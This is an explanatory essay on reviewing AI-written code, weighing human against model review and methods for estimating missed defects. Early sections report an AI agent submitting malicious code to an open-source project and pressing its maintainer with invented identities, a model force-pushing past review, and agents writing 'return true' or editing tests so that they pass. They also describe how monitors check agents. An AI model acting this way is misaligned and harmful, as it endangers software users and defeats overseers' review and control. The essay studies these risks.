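A model that writes code can also pressure human reviewers. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, describes a case from a cybersecurity exercise the institute ran in July. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, then used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which cites Reuters, a university student had warned the maintainer that the code was harmful.

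AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The conditions were unusual, since AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a set-up mistake also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI is not certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. These rates therefore can't be applied to coding agents in ordinary use.

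The case shows that a model can campaign for its own change to be accepted and that people can resist, though one refusal doesn't show how often they would. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The incident did not test whether a reviewer model would have caught the code.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic review their own code

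OpenAI's reviewer reads every pull request inside the company, and many engineers also run it before they submit a change. Trębacz and colleagues present it as one of several defences, alongside monitoring of a model's reasoning and actions. They report, without giving figures, that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix. They warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

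Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which assesses the risk that its models could cause catastrophic harm, describes how the company reviews code. People review most of the nontrivial code used directly to develop and run models before it enters the shared codebases, but only some research code. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for common errors, obvious security flaws and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and what it does. At the time of the report, this model was Claude Opus 4.5, although the company's best model was Opus 4.6. Where appropriate, automatic tests confirm that security rules still hold, for example that two machines that must not communicate cannot do so.

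Anthropic also uses the more elaborate reviewer that it sells. It says in the product's launch post that the tool won't approve changes, because approval is "still a human call". But a person may approve a change after only a brief review, and few of Anthropic's pull requests received substantive comments before it introduced the tool.

People oversee Claude less closely while it is still writing the code. According to the risk report, most of Anthropic's users let Claude Code edit files and run simple commands without asking for approval each time, though employees often skim or read the results. People approve less routine commands themselves, but they pay little attention because very few are malicious. Very rarely, Opus 4.6 also tried to force-push to a project's main branch, which overwrites the shared version directly. Such a change can bypass pull request review, so a team that relies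 on review has to configure its server to reject force-pushes to that branch.

Anthropic therefore also has a model check records of Claude's work for misaligned actions. In February, for more than 90 percent of employees, this model checked at least 10 percent of Claude's code edits and commands. Each check also covered everything Claude had done earlier in the task. In pilot tests on four sets of staged records, the model caught between 91 and 100 percent of the harmful ones. The sets ranged from 5 to 187 records. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models.

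The pilot results cover detection, but how well alarms are handled afterwards is less certain. Each week, the supervisor raised about 10,000 alarms. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, discarded common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full records. Anthropic had not tested the model that discards false alarms, so nobody knew how many real cases it threw away. Anthropic also had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations would catch a misaligned model, though it expected them to catch blatant cases but possibly not subtle ones.

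### What outsiders can verify

Most of these figures come only from the companies. An outsider can run either company's reviewer on other code, but can't check how often OpenAI's merged changes need repair or how carefully Anthropic's employees read a diff. Anthropic also redacted parts of its risk report for public safety reasons.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined some of Anthropic's reasoning and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). It also found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers a different part of the risk report, raised no objection to how Anthropic presented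 the evidence. It recommended better surveys of how employees use the models, with a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

Such reviews can find gaps in an argument, but they don't measure how well code review works inside the company. To measure that, an outsider would need permission to plant harmless defects in the company's pull requests and count how many of them human and model reviewers approve.

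Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's own models, reviewed the August 2026 edition of the company's risk report with access to internal messages, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mythos 5 was also responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review but had not, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In the same edition, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

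### Keeping pace with the writer, and where the chain ends

Supporters of model review say that only models can keep up with the code that models write. Trębacz and colleagues write that the volume of this code quickly exceeds what people can oversee thoroughly, and Anthropic already calls human review a bottleneck. McAleese and colleagues argue that models will keep getting more intelligent while people will not, so people will be less and less able to judge the code without help, even when they have time to read all of it.

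The opposing argument is that trust in a chain of models has to rest on something other than a model. If one model reviews the code and another checks the reviewer, the team still needs a reason to trust the second model. Anthropic's practice supports this. It uses Claude models to run and score parts of its safety audits, and says its trust in them comes primarily from dozens of hours people spent reviewing their output. OpenAI's researchers likewise relied on people to create or confirm the bugs they used to test their reviewer models.

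Those audits also show that such trust can be misplaced, since a favourable result from a set of models evidently did not guarantee that the audited model would behave safely. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. The models that ran or scored the tests may not have been at fault, because the tests may have been too narrow.

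Supporters of model review can reply that people also review code poorly. The contractors in the CriticGPT study caught fewer inserted bugs than the models, and programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues accepted most of the silent defects. Adding a final human review as a formality would improve very little. Tests are a partial alternative, because a failing test is good evidence whoever wrote it. But passing tests are good evidence only if the cases are well chosen, and the hardcoded delivery function passes both of its tests.

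Someone therefore has to decide what the code should do. In the web shop, that is the owners, who know that an order of 70 euros should ship free and that refunds must never exceed the payment. Even many reviewer models can't reliably work out such rules from code that breaks them. The case for a human check is therefore stronger than the case for relying on models alone, though models should read every change. The person's time is best spent comparing what the change does with what the owners wanted, and examining some of the changes that the models approved. A person who reads only what the models flagged can dismiss false alarms but won't find the problems the models missed.

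## Deciding which changes a person must read

Even if models read every change, a team has to decide which ones a person should read too. Monperrus would require human review only for a few high-risk kinds of change. Some open-source projects require it for every change, and some companies sort changes by risk and have people read the riskiest.

### The case for ending mandatory review

Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, makes three claims, all based on earlier studies. One is that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost and on more changes than people can. They can look for defects, enforce conventions and write explanations that spread knowledge. Besides the diff that a person reads, an agent can read the full files, the tests and the project's history, then write a fix and run the tests at any hour.

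Most of his evidence that agents review well comes from two works from 2022 and 2023, before coding agents were in common use. His newer figures come from SWE-bench, where he says the best agents score above 80 percent. But SWE-bench measures how often agents fix reported problems, so it doesn't test whether they can notice unreported ones, as a reviewer must. Newer studies of review are less favourable, especially on design, where all four tools in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues did poorly.

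Monperrus replies that design belongs in design documents and separate architecture reviews, since pull request reviewers rarely comment on it. This is a fair answer for decisions a team makes deliberately. But an agent can also depart from the agreed design during a routine change, and nobody will notice unless a person or a model compares the code with the design document.

He also claims that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. He argues that people can't see subtle errors in plausible code, so they approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. His source is the 2015 study by Czerwonka and colleagues, which could not have covered model-written code. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues partly supports him, because programmers accepted most of the silent defects. But they resolved 39 percent, which would have got through without human review unless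 a model caught them.

This claim also holds that agents' output grows while people's capacity to review it doesn't. Trellis (2026) reports that its developers' output grew 55 percent after they adopted coding agents, while review comments grew 19 percent. It concludes that the burden on reviewers fell per unit of code, but the same numbers would appear if reviewers had begun to skim. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold, so a team can lose most of its human review without deciding to.

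Monperrus's remaining claim is that the time and delay of human review now outweigh its benefits. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their hours on it, and changes often wait more than a day. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for people to find, but reading takes as long as before. The reasoning is sound, but he doesn't estimate how many defects agents miss or how much harm those defects do, so he can't show that this is already true. He also calls agents' reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic's take about 20 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's results varied widely between Song's three runs.

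He would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. They would also handle changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen, and any change that an agent is unsure about. These exceptions could cover a lot of code. In the web shop, the rule that refunds must never exceed the payment might exist only in the owners' heads and in the lines that the agent deleted. An agent may also be sure of a change when it shouldn't be, since most of the models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment accepted most of the wrong implementations.

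To catch such mistakes, Monperrus suggests requiring several different agents to all agree before a change merges, so any one of them can block it. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 26 percent of correct programs, as three of the models did in Jin and Chen's experiment, and do so independently, together they will block 45 percent of correct programs. Both will also miss some of the same defects, because different models share many blind spots. Monperrus concedes that there is no complete defence against instructions hidden in the code under review.

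### The case for a person at every merge

The LLVM project, whose compiler tools many programming languages use, lets people contribute code written with any tool, but they must read all of the model's code themselves before asking anyone else to, and must be able to answer questions about it. Its policy also bans review tools that post comments no person has checked. The maintainers of some Perl modules promise in *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) that a human maintainer reviews every pull request before it merges, whether a person or a model drafted it. That rate is about 27 pull requests a day, which would take more than four hours to read even at ten minutes each.

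One argument for such rules is that people find problems that models miss. Lyle (2026) reviews changes to the Haskell compiler GHC. He starts with Claude's findings, most of which are legitimate, then reads the code himself and often finds major issues that Claude missed. This is one reviewer's experience, but it agrees with the studies in which people and models noticed different problems.

Another argument for human review is that companies and courts usually expect a named person to have made a decision, and automatic approval leaves nobody accountable for any harm the change causes. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* warns that existing regulation is not ready for software that no person has reviewed. Monperrus answers that privacy and fairness should be handled through requirements and monitoring after release, and that models can pass doubtful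 cases to people.

A team can also name a responsible person without having anyone read every line. At Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, an AI reviewer can approve a pull request that an agent wrote, but only a person can merge it, and that person is accountable for it. This rule satisfies auditors, but it does not help find defects if the person merges without looking at the change. Accountability is therefore a good reason to give every change an owner who can explain its purpose, how the team checked it and how to undo it. For accountability alone, the owner needs to read the code only when they could not otherwise explain those things.

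Understanding is the hardest benefit of human review to replace. LLVM's maintainers review newcomers' work partly to train future maintainers, and they point out that nobody learns anything when a contributor passes reviewers' comments on to a model. They also forbid the use of AI on simple tasks set aside for beginners. Maruccia reports in *Zig project leader says AI-generated code contributions are "invariably garbage"* that Andrew Kelley, who created the Zig programming language, calls this investment "contributor poker". His team spends time on weak contributions because some of the people who send them become valuable colleagues, and he rejects AI contributions because he thinks they ruin that bet.

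Monperrus expects agents to explain each change as it merges, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to make up for the lost conversations. An explanation helps only if it is correct and someone reads it. A team that stops reading code may not notice what it has lost until a service fails at night and nobody on duty knows how it works. But reading every diff is an inefficient way to prevent this. A team could instead give each part of the program an owner who reads the whole part every few months and explains it to a colleague.

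The strongest argument against reading everything is the experience of people who have tried. Even Rouault, who maintains the mapping library GDAL, called its experiment with AI contributions a failure because he could not cope with the mental strain of reviewing them. Javier (2026) replied that AI had made the relationship between pull request authors and reviewers "completely unbalanced". Lorenzo Stoakes gave up several of his reviewing duties for the Linux kernel and said that about half of what he saw was AI slop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

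*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents with large projects estimated that nearly a third of incoming changes were low-quality or AI-generated. This is not a defect rate, because it includes AI-generated code of any quality. Their main worry was burnout. Three in four maintainers already use AI to help vet contributions. The burden can also ease. The leader of the curl project said in 2025 that it was overwhelmed by worthless AI security reports, but by April 2026 he was receiving very good ones, almost all made with AI's help.

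### A procedure for sorting changes

Teams that sort changes try to save people's attention for the code where it matters most. They can do this by asking five questions about each change:

1. How much damage could it do if it is wrong? Consider money, personal data, permissions and the number of people affected.
2. How easily can the team reverse it? A switch can turn off a new page at once, but nothing can recall an email or restore deleted data that has no backup.
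3. How strong are the tests and the specification? Look for a written rule, and for test cases that someone other than the writer model chose.
4. Does the code handle untrusted input, such as uploaded files, text from users or data from another company?
5. Is the design new? Other code will copy or depend on a new structure, so mistakes in it spread.

The answers about damage and reversal show what an escaped defect would cost. The other three indicate how likely a defect is to exist and get past the tests and the model reviewer. If the possible cost is very high, a person should read the change however good the tests are. The team can rank the rest by cost multiplied by likelihood and read from the top until the available hours run out. In the web shop, this might give:

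| Change | Cost of a defect | Chance that one gets through | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colour for the order button | Low, easy to undo | Low | Model |
| Free delivery from 50 euros | Moderate, since the shop can repay customers | Low once a test covers exactly 50 euros | Model |
| Import of suppliers' price lists | Moderate | High, with outside files and a new design | Person, if time allows |
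| Clearer refund messages | High, since the shop may not recover the money | High, since no test refunds an order twice | Person |
| Deletion of inactive accounts | Very high without a backup | Any | Person |

The refund change would seem harmless from its description, so the sorting has to depend on which code a change touches. A change labelled as a fix can also be dangerous. In November, Linus Torvalds merged a set of file-system changes for the Linux kernel that added 41,197 lines, and warned that both people and AI still add bugs when they fix things. LinuxStans' *Why Linus Torvalds Is Furious About an AI-Heavy Linux Pull* (2026) calculates that all but about 3,500 of the changed lines were in test files, so the line count was also a poor guide to risk.

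*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes how Rewind decides which changes a person must read. In its example, a twelve-line database change can lock a table of fifty million rows and stop the service, while three thousand lines of regenerated code may carry almost no risk. At Rewind, more than a dozen model reviewers each look for one kind of problem. An ordinary program, which the team can test and explain to an auditor, then turns their findings into a decision. A policy file lists code that always needs a human reviewer, including code that handles logins, permissions, secrets or encryption, or that changes who may approve future changes. A model proposed the entries for each repository, and people corrected them.

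Rewind also sends changes of more than about ten thousand lines to a person. Size is a poor measure of a change's danger, but it affects how well anyone can read it. At 300 lines an hour, reading ten thousand lines takes over 33 hours, so the author should split such a change before review.

In the first two weeks, the system approved about 40 percent of pull requests without requiring human review, at an average cost of 73 cents per review. When people also reviewed a change it had approved, they agreed about 99 percent of the time, and North knows of no reverted change or incident among those approvals. These results are promising but are weak evidence of safety, because the system only gave advice during one of the two weeks and many of the changes were one-line version updates. The human reviewers could also see the system's verdict, which may have influenced theirs.

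North borrowed part of the idea from the software company Intercom, which approves more than 19 percent of its pull requests without a human reviewer. Intercom points out that a person had approved every change that caused its past outages, but if every change needed a person's approval at the time, this would be true however good the reviewers were. Intercom also reverts 0.53 percent of AI-written backend changes and 5.39 percent of human-written ones. That comparison groups changes by who wrote them rather than who approved them, and developers may give agents the easier tasks.

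### What reading costs and what it finds

Suppose a team merges 400 changes a week, averaging 200 lines each. Reading those 80,000 lines would take about 267 hours at an assumed 300 lines an hour, or twice as long at Fagan's 150. If each developer spends six hours a week on review, as at Microsoft, the team would need about 44 developers to read everything at the faster speed.

If people instead read the riskiest tenth of the changes, they have 40 to read. A random 5 percent sample of the other 360 adds 18, to check whether the sorting misses risky changes. The 58 changes contain 11,600 lines and take about 39 hours to read, which six or seven developers can manage between them.

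Whether to read one more change depends on this balance:

value of reading = P(defect remains) × reader's recall × cost of the defect − time to read

A person takes 40 minutes to read a 200-line change. If 5 percent of changes still contain a defect after the tests and the model review, and a person would catch 40 percent of those defects, reading a change has a 2 percent chance of finding one. Reading the change is worthwhile if an escaped defect would create more than 40 ÷ 0.02 = 2,000 minutes of work, or about 33 hours.

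The calculation for the whole team assumes that each defective change contains one defect and that the sorting puts half of the defective changes in the riskiest tenth. The table's last column shows the 228 hours the team saves, divided by the number of additional defects it would have found by reading every change.

| Changes still defective | Reader's recall | Found by reading all 400 | Found by reading the 58 | Hours per additional defect |
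|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 300 |
| 1% | 80% | 3.2 | 1.7 | 150 |
| 5% | 40% | 8 | 4.2 | 60 |
| 5% | 80% | 16 | 8.4 | 30 |
| 20% | 40% | 32 | 16.8 | 15 |
| 20% | 80% | 64 | 33.6 | 7.5 |

When 5 percent of changes are defective and readers find 40 percent of the defects, the team should read everything only if a typical defect in the lower-risk changes causes more than 60 hours of work. This is unlikely if the sorting has worked, because the defects that cause the most work should be in the riskiest tenth. With 20 percent defective and good readers, reading everything is easier to justify, though the team should also ask why its tests and model reviewer missed so many defects.

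Monperrus's argument about cost can be tested with the same figures. Suppose 10 percent of changes are defective when the agent finishes them. If the model reviewer finds half of the defects, 5 percent of changes remain defective, and a reader with 40 percent recall needs 60 hours to find each additional defect. If the model finds nine tenths, 1 percent remain defective and the reader needs 300 hours. In the second case he would be right about most changes, but a team has to measure the model's recall on its own code before it can assume recall that high.

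How well the changes are sorted also matters. If the riskiest tenth contained only a tenth of the defective changes, the 58 readings would find about one defect instead of four in the 5 percent case. Reading the rest would then take 33 hours per additional defect, so a team that doesn't trust its sorting has more reason to read beyond the riskiest tenth.

Having a second person read the riskiest 40 changes, which takes about 27 hours, may be a better use of time than reading the rest. In the 5 percent case, the first reader misses six of the ten defects in those changes. A second reader who also catches 40 percent should find 2.4 of those six, which is about 11 hours of reading per defect. Two people tend to miss the same defects, so the actual time per defect is higher, but it would have to be more than five times as high to reach 60 hours.

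### When an old program serves as the specification

Better tests can reduce how much code people need to read. The largest demonstration is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that Claude agents translated its 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days. The port added just over a million lines, which would take one person about 3,400 hours to read at 300 lines an hour. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun.

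Bun already had a set of tests that did not depend on the language Bun was written in. The tests make more than a million checks on each of three operating systems. Sumner merged the port only after every test passed, with none deleted or skipped. Rust's compiler also helped by rejecting several kinds of memory error. The agents had about 1,600 compiler errors to fix, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*.

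Two other Claude agents reviewed each piece of translated code in fresh sessions, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. In one case, they caught code that would have released the same memory twice. Sumner read much of the new code beside the old and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. When a mistake kept recurring, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

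By July, the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Most of the regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, the old program did some necessary work inside an assertion. Rust leaves out that kind of assertion in the version that users receive, so the new program did the work only in the developers' test version. A person comparing the two programs line by line could easily have missed this.

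Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the port since June. Willison (2026) confirmed the port was in use by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program. That doesn't show how many defects remain, and the count of 19 includes only those someone had noticed. The method also depends on having an old program that already gives the right answers, which a team building a new feature doesn't have.

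### When examples and scenarios replace reading

A large collection of examples can partly fill that role. Stannard's *Software 2.0* describes a parser whose code he rarely reads. It breaks shell commands into their parts so that his AI assistant, Netclaw, can tell whether a user has already approved a command of that kind. He extracted thousands of commands from Netclaw's records, and he can check in less than a minute that each new version of the parser still analyses all of them correctly. When a fault appears in use, he adds it to the collection. The parser has a narrow job, and it reports when a command is too complex to analyse.

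Stannard reports that the parser has been in use for months and that thousands of installations depend on it. Regressions occur, and he usually finds and analyses them within a day or two. He doesn't say how often the parser has led Netclaw to run a command that nobody approved, which is the failure that matters most. The collection shows that the parser can handle commands like those an assistant has already issued, but it is weaker evidence that the parser can handle commands an attacker has written to mislead it. Under the sorting procedure, a person should read at least the code that determines when a command is too complex to analyse. Stannard thinks people should read most model-written code, because few programs are this narrow and easy to check.

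The AI team at StrongDM, a security software company, does not allow people to write or review code, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). McCarthy, the company's technology chief, reports that ordinary tests were not enough, because agents sometimes wrote `return true` to pass them. An agent could also change a test to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, descriptions of what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. A model judges what share of the attempts at these scenarios would probably satisfy the user.

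The team built copies of services such as Slack and Jira and runs thousands of scenarios an hour on them, which lets it test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. Keeping the scenarios away from the model that writes the code is an improvement on tests that the model can edit. But an average score can hide a rare disaster. If 999 out of 1,000 attempts satisfy the user and the other exposes a customer's passwords, the score is still 99.9 percent. Code can also pass every scenario and fail for customers if a copy behaves differently from the real service.

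Willison (2026) saw a demonstration of the system before the team published its account, so there is evidence besides McCarthy's description that it exists. McCarthy gives no figures for defects, incidents or security flaws, so nobody can tell whether the scenarios caught the problems a human reader would have caught.

### When nobody agrees to read the code

Joel Reymont wanted to find errors in compiled OCaml programs more easily, so he used Claude Code to add the necessary support to the compiler. He submitted the 13,000-line change to the OCaml project, which was already short of reviewers. At 300 lines an hour, it would have taken at least 43 hours to read. No maintainer was willing to review it, so Gabriel Scherer closed the pull request (21CTO, *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*).

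Reymont had used several substitutes for human review. In *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, he says a model from OpenAI reviewed Claude's code, Claude fixed the problems it found, and all the tests passed. He had supervised the agents for several days and felt able to explain the result. None of this addressed Scherer's other objections: nobody had discussed the design beforehand, the maintainers would have had to look after the code for years, and a related project was already developing the same feature. Some files also listed one of that project's contributors as their author, and Reymont said the AI had chosen the name.

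OCaml does not ban AI-written code. One participant in JF's forum discussion *Rejecting AI-generated code* describes the project's policy as fairly lenient and based on merit. The maintainers refused this code without reviewing it in full, so the refusal doesn't show that the code was bad. A short design proposal would have let them accept or decline the work before there were 13,000 lines to read.

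## Measuring how many defects a review process misses

The cost of reading a change depends on the share of changes that are still defective after model review and the share of those defects that a reader catches. The previous section assumed both figures, but a team can estimate them for its own code by planting defects, tracing defects that escaped review, re-reading a random sample of approved changes or comparing two reviewers' findings. All four methods tend to make review look better than it is, though for different reasons.

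### Planting defects

In the 1970s, some programmers inserted known bugs into a program and counted how many the testers found. For code review, the steps are:

1. Choose realistic defects, preferably ones that escaped the team's own review in the past, and put each into an ordinary pull request.
2. Before anyone reviews it, write down what will count as finding the defect, with an input that makes the program fail. Run that input on the code with and without the defect.
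3. Put these pull requests in the normal queue with some correct ones. Reviewers should know that the team runs such tests, but not which changes belong to one. An automatic lock must keep the defective changes from merging.
4. Count a defect as found only if a comment identifies it. Then tell the reviewer and close the pull request.

The check in step 2 can change the result. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review circuit designs written in Verilog. Six of the 120 supposedly faulty designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all the bugs the models had apparently missed. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes a good safeguard, which is to write a scoring rule before opening each pull request and require it to detect the defect in the changed code but not in the original.

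Step 4 matters because a reviewer can reject a faulty change for the wrong reason. In Mahmud's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74 percent of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41 percent.

If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted defects, their measured recall is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 36 to 81 percent. They would have a 2.5 percent chance of finding 12 or more if their true recall were 36 percent, and the same chance of finding 12 or fewer if it were 81 percent. A team that finds 12 of 20 one quarter and 15 of 20 the next therefore can't tell whether its reviewers have improved. If they find 60 of 100 instead, the interval narrows to about 50 to 70 percent.

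Reviewing the same defects repeatedly is no substitute for testing on more defects. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran several review set-ups three times each on eight planted defects. One set-up found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14, a significant difference if the runs are independent (p = 0.017). But the three runs on a defect usually all succeeded or all failed. When Kwon treated the eight defects as the independent units instead, p rose to 0.0625.

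Planted defects also give an estimate of how many real defects remain, if the two kinds are equally hard to find. Cameron (2013) states this assumption in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*. Suppose the reviewers who found 12 of 20 planted defects also found 30 real ones. At 60 percent recall, the code held 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 real defects, so 20 remain. Using the ends of the interval for recall instead gives a range of 7 to 53 remaining defects.

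The assumption often fails because planted defects are easier to spot than real ones. On 42 designs with both kinds, the models Mahmud tested missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6 percent) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8 percent). The real bugs were mostly failed attempts by code-writing models. Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug changes one visible symbol, such as a comparison sign, while a model's own bug sits in code that looks right throughout. The result comes from circuit designs. A team can avoid the problem by saving its code-writing model's failed attempts and planting those.

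Some planted defects are implausible. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which rates planted bugs for realism from 1 to 5, gives the lowest rating to overt sabotage with made-up comments justifying it. Planted defects can also be harder to find than ordinary ones, as in the CriticGPT study, where contractors chose bugs that a model had already missed at least once. The mix of defects also affects measured recall. The four review agents in *CR-Bench* (2026) found severe defects considerably more often than minor ones, so a test made up of severe defects would overstate their recall on ordinary code.

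### Counting the working code a reviewer breaks

The correct pull requests in the queue show how often a reviewer objects to code that works. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), models reviewed 47 planted defects and 69 defect-free changes. Each model caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the defect-free changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most defect-free changes. Most of the objections to defect-free changes were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so someone has to read an objection before counting it as a false alarm.

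If the reviewer edits code, the team should run the same tests before and after each edit. If a reviewer receives 40 working changes, edits 10 of them, and 3 of those then fail, the reviewer has broken 7.5 percent of the working changes and 30 percent of those it edited. The first figure measures the overall harm from review, and the second shows how far to trust the reviewer's edits. The team should record these regressions separately from the fixes, because a net gain can hide them.

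Tests won't reveal every regression. The web shop could also run last month's refunds through the old and new versions of the refund function and compare the results. The records must include orders with more than one refund, or the missing check will go unnoticed again.

### Tracing escaped defects

When someone reports a bug in the released program, the team can find out which review let it through:

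1. Find the change that introduced the bug. The version history shows who last edited the faulty lines, but that edit may only have changed the formatting. Run the failing input on the versions before and after the suspected change to confirm it.
2. Read the record of that review. Note who or what reviewed the change, how large it was, what information the reviewer had, and whether anyone raised the problem.
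3. Record why the defect got through. A reviewer who never saw the requirement needs different help from one whose correct comment the author dismissed.
4. Add a test for the bug, and save the original change for planting later.

Some bugs have no such review because they were in the code from the start. The instructions for judges in *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of bug-finding agents, allow for bugs of this kind.

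Tracing gives the number and types of known escapes, and it is the best source of realistic defects to plant. It can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many defects are still unreported. The reports are also a biased sample. A customer charged for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros may complain, but one refunded 100 euros on an order of 80 probably won't.

*Active-SWE* (2026) suggests that such records omit many bugs. It had coding agents look for bugs without a bug report to guide them, and human experts compared the confirmed bugs with those on record. Only 48 percent of the confirmed bugs found by Claude Opus 4.8, and 10 percent of those found by GPT-5.5, matched a recorded bug.

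Recent changes will also seem safer than old ones because their bugs have had less time to appear. A fair comparison counts only the bugs reported within a fixed period after each merge, such as 90 days, and leaves out changes that haven't yet reached that age.

### Re-reading a random sample

A sample audit finds defects that nobody has reported. The team draws approved changes at random and gives them to a careful reader who has the requirement, plenty of time and the means to run the code. The reader doesn't see the original review, because its verdict could sway them. The team then confirms each suspected defect with a failing input.

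Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, consider systems in which several agents select items for a person to judge. They prove that determining recall without assumptions about how the agents err requires judgments on items the agents did not select. The sample of these items doesn't have to grow with the number of agents.

Suppose a team merges 1,600 changes in a month, re-reads 100 of them and finds a defect in 4. The team would estimate that 4 percent of the merged changes, or 64, are defective, but the 95 percent interval is 1.1 to 9.9 percent, or about 18 to 159 changes. If review stopped 96 defective changes that month, it caught 96 of an estimated 160, or 60 percent, with a range of roughly 38 to 84 percent.

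The reader will miss some defects too. If they catch only 40 percent of the defects in the sample, about 160 merged changes are defective instead of 64, and review caught only 38 percent. The team can plant a few defects in the sample to measure the reader's recall and correct for it.

Auditing 100 changes of 200 lines each takes 67 hours, even at an ordinary reading speed of 300 lines an hour. Smaller samples can be combined over time, but a single one is weak evidence. If a weekly sample of 18 changes contains no defects, the true defect rate could still be as high as 19 percent. After eight such weeks, the upper limit falls to about 2.5 percent, assuming the reader misses nothing.

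### Comparing two reviewers' findings

The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives an estimate of the total number of defects without planting any or re-reading anything. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second group. If half of the second group is marked, about half of the whole population probably is too.

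In code review, each reviewer works alone on the same code. The team confirms every finding, matches those that describe the same defect, and counts the overlap. Here are the counts for Claude Opus 4.6 (A) and GPT-5.4 (B), the two reviewers in Song's experiment:

| | Found by B | Missed by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Missed by A | 29 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 64 | unknown | unknown |

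A found 35 of B's 64 defects, or about 55 percent. If A is equally good at finding the defects that B missed, then A's 56 defects are also 55 percent of the total:

found by A ÷ total defects = found by both ÷ found by B

Rearranging this gives the formula that Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) take from biology in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*:

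total defects = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = 56 × 64 ÷ 35 ≈ 102

The reviewers found 85 different defects between them, so they missed an estimated 17. They actually missed 65 of the 150 planted defects.

If the reviewers have no findings in common, the formula divides by zero. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) recommends Chapman's version, which avoids this by adding 1 to each of the three counts and subtracting 1 from the result. Here it also gives about 102.

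### Why the estimate is too low

The formula is valid only if each reviewer is as likely to find a defect the other found as one the other missed. This condition fails when some defects are harder to find than others, even if the reviewers never influence each other.

Suppose a program has 100 defects. Each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 40 + 5 = 45 defects. Both find 32 of the easy ones (50 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 0.5 of the hard ones (50 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 32.5 in all. The estimate is 45 × 45 ÷ 32.5 ≈ 62, although there are 100. The easy defects produce nearly all the overlap, which makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are. For two equally able reviewers, the general result is:

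estimate ≈ true total × m² ÷ (m² + v)

Here m is the average chance of finding a defect and v is the variance of that chance across defects. The estimate is right only if v is zero, and it falls as the defects differ more in how hard they are to find. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* reports that Eckhardt and Lee (1985) used the same reasoning in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* to show why separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

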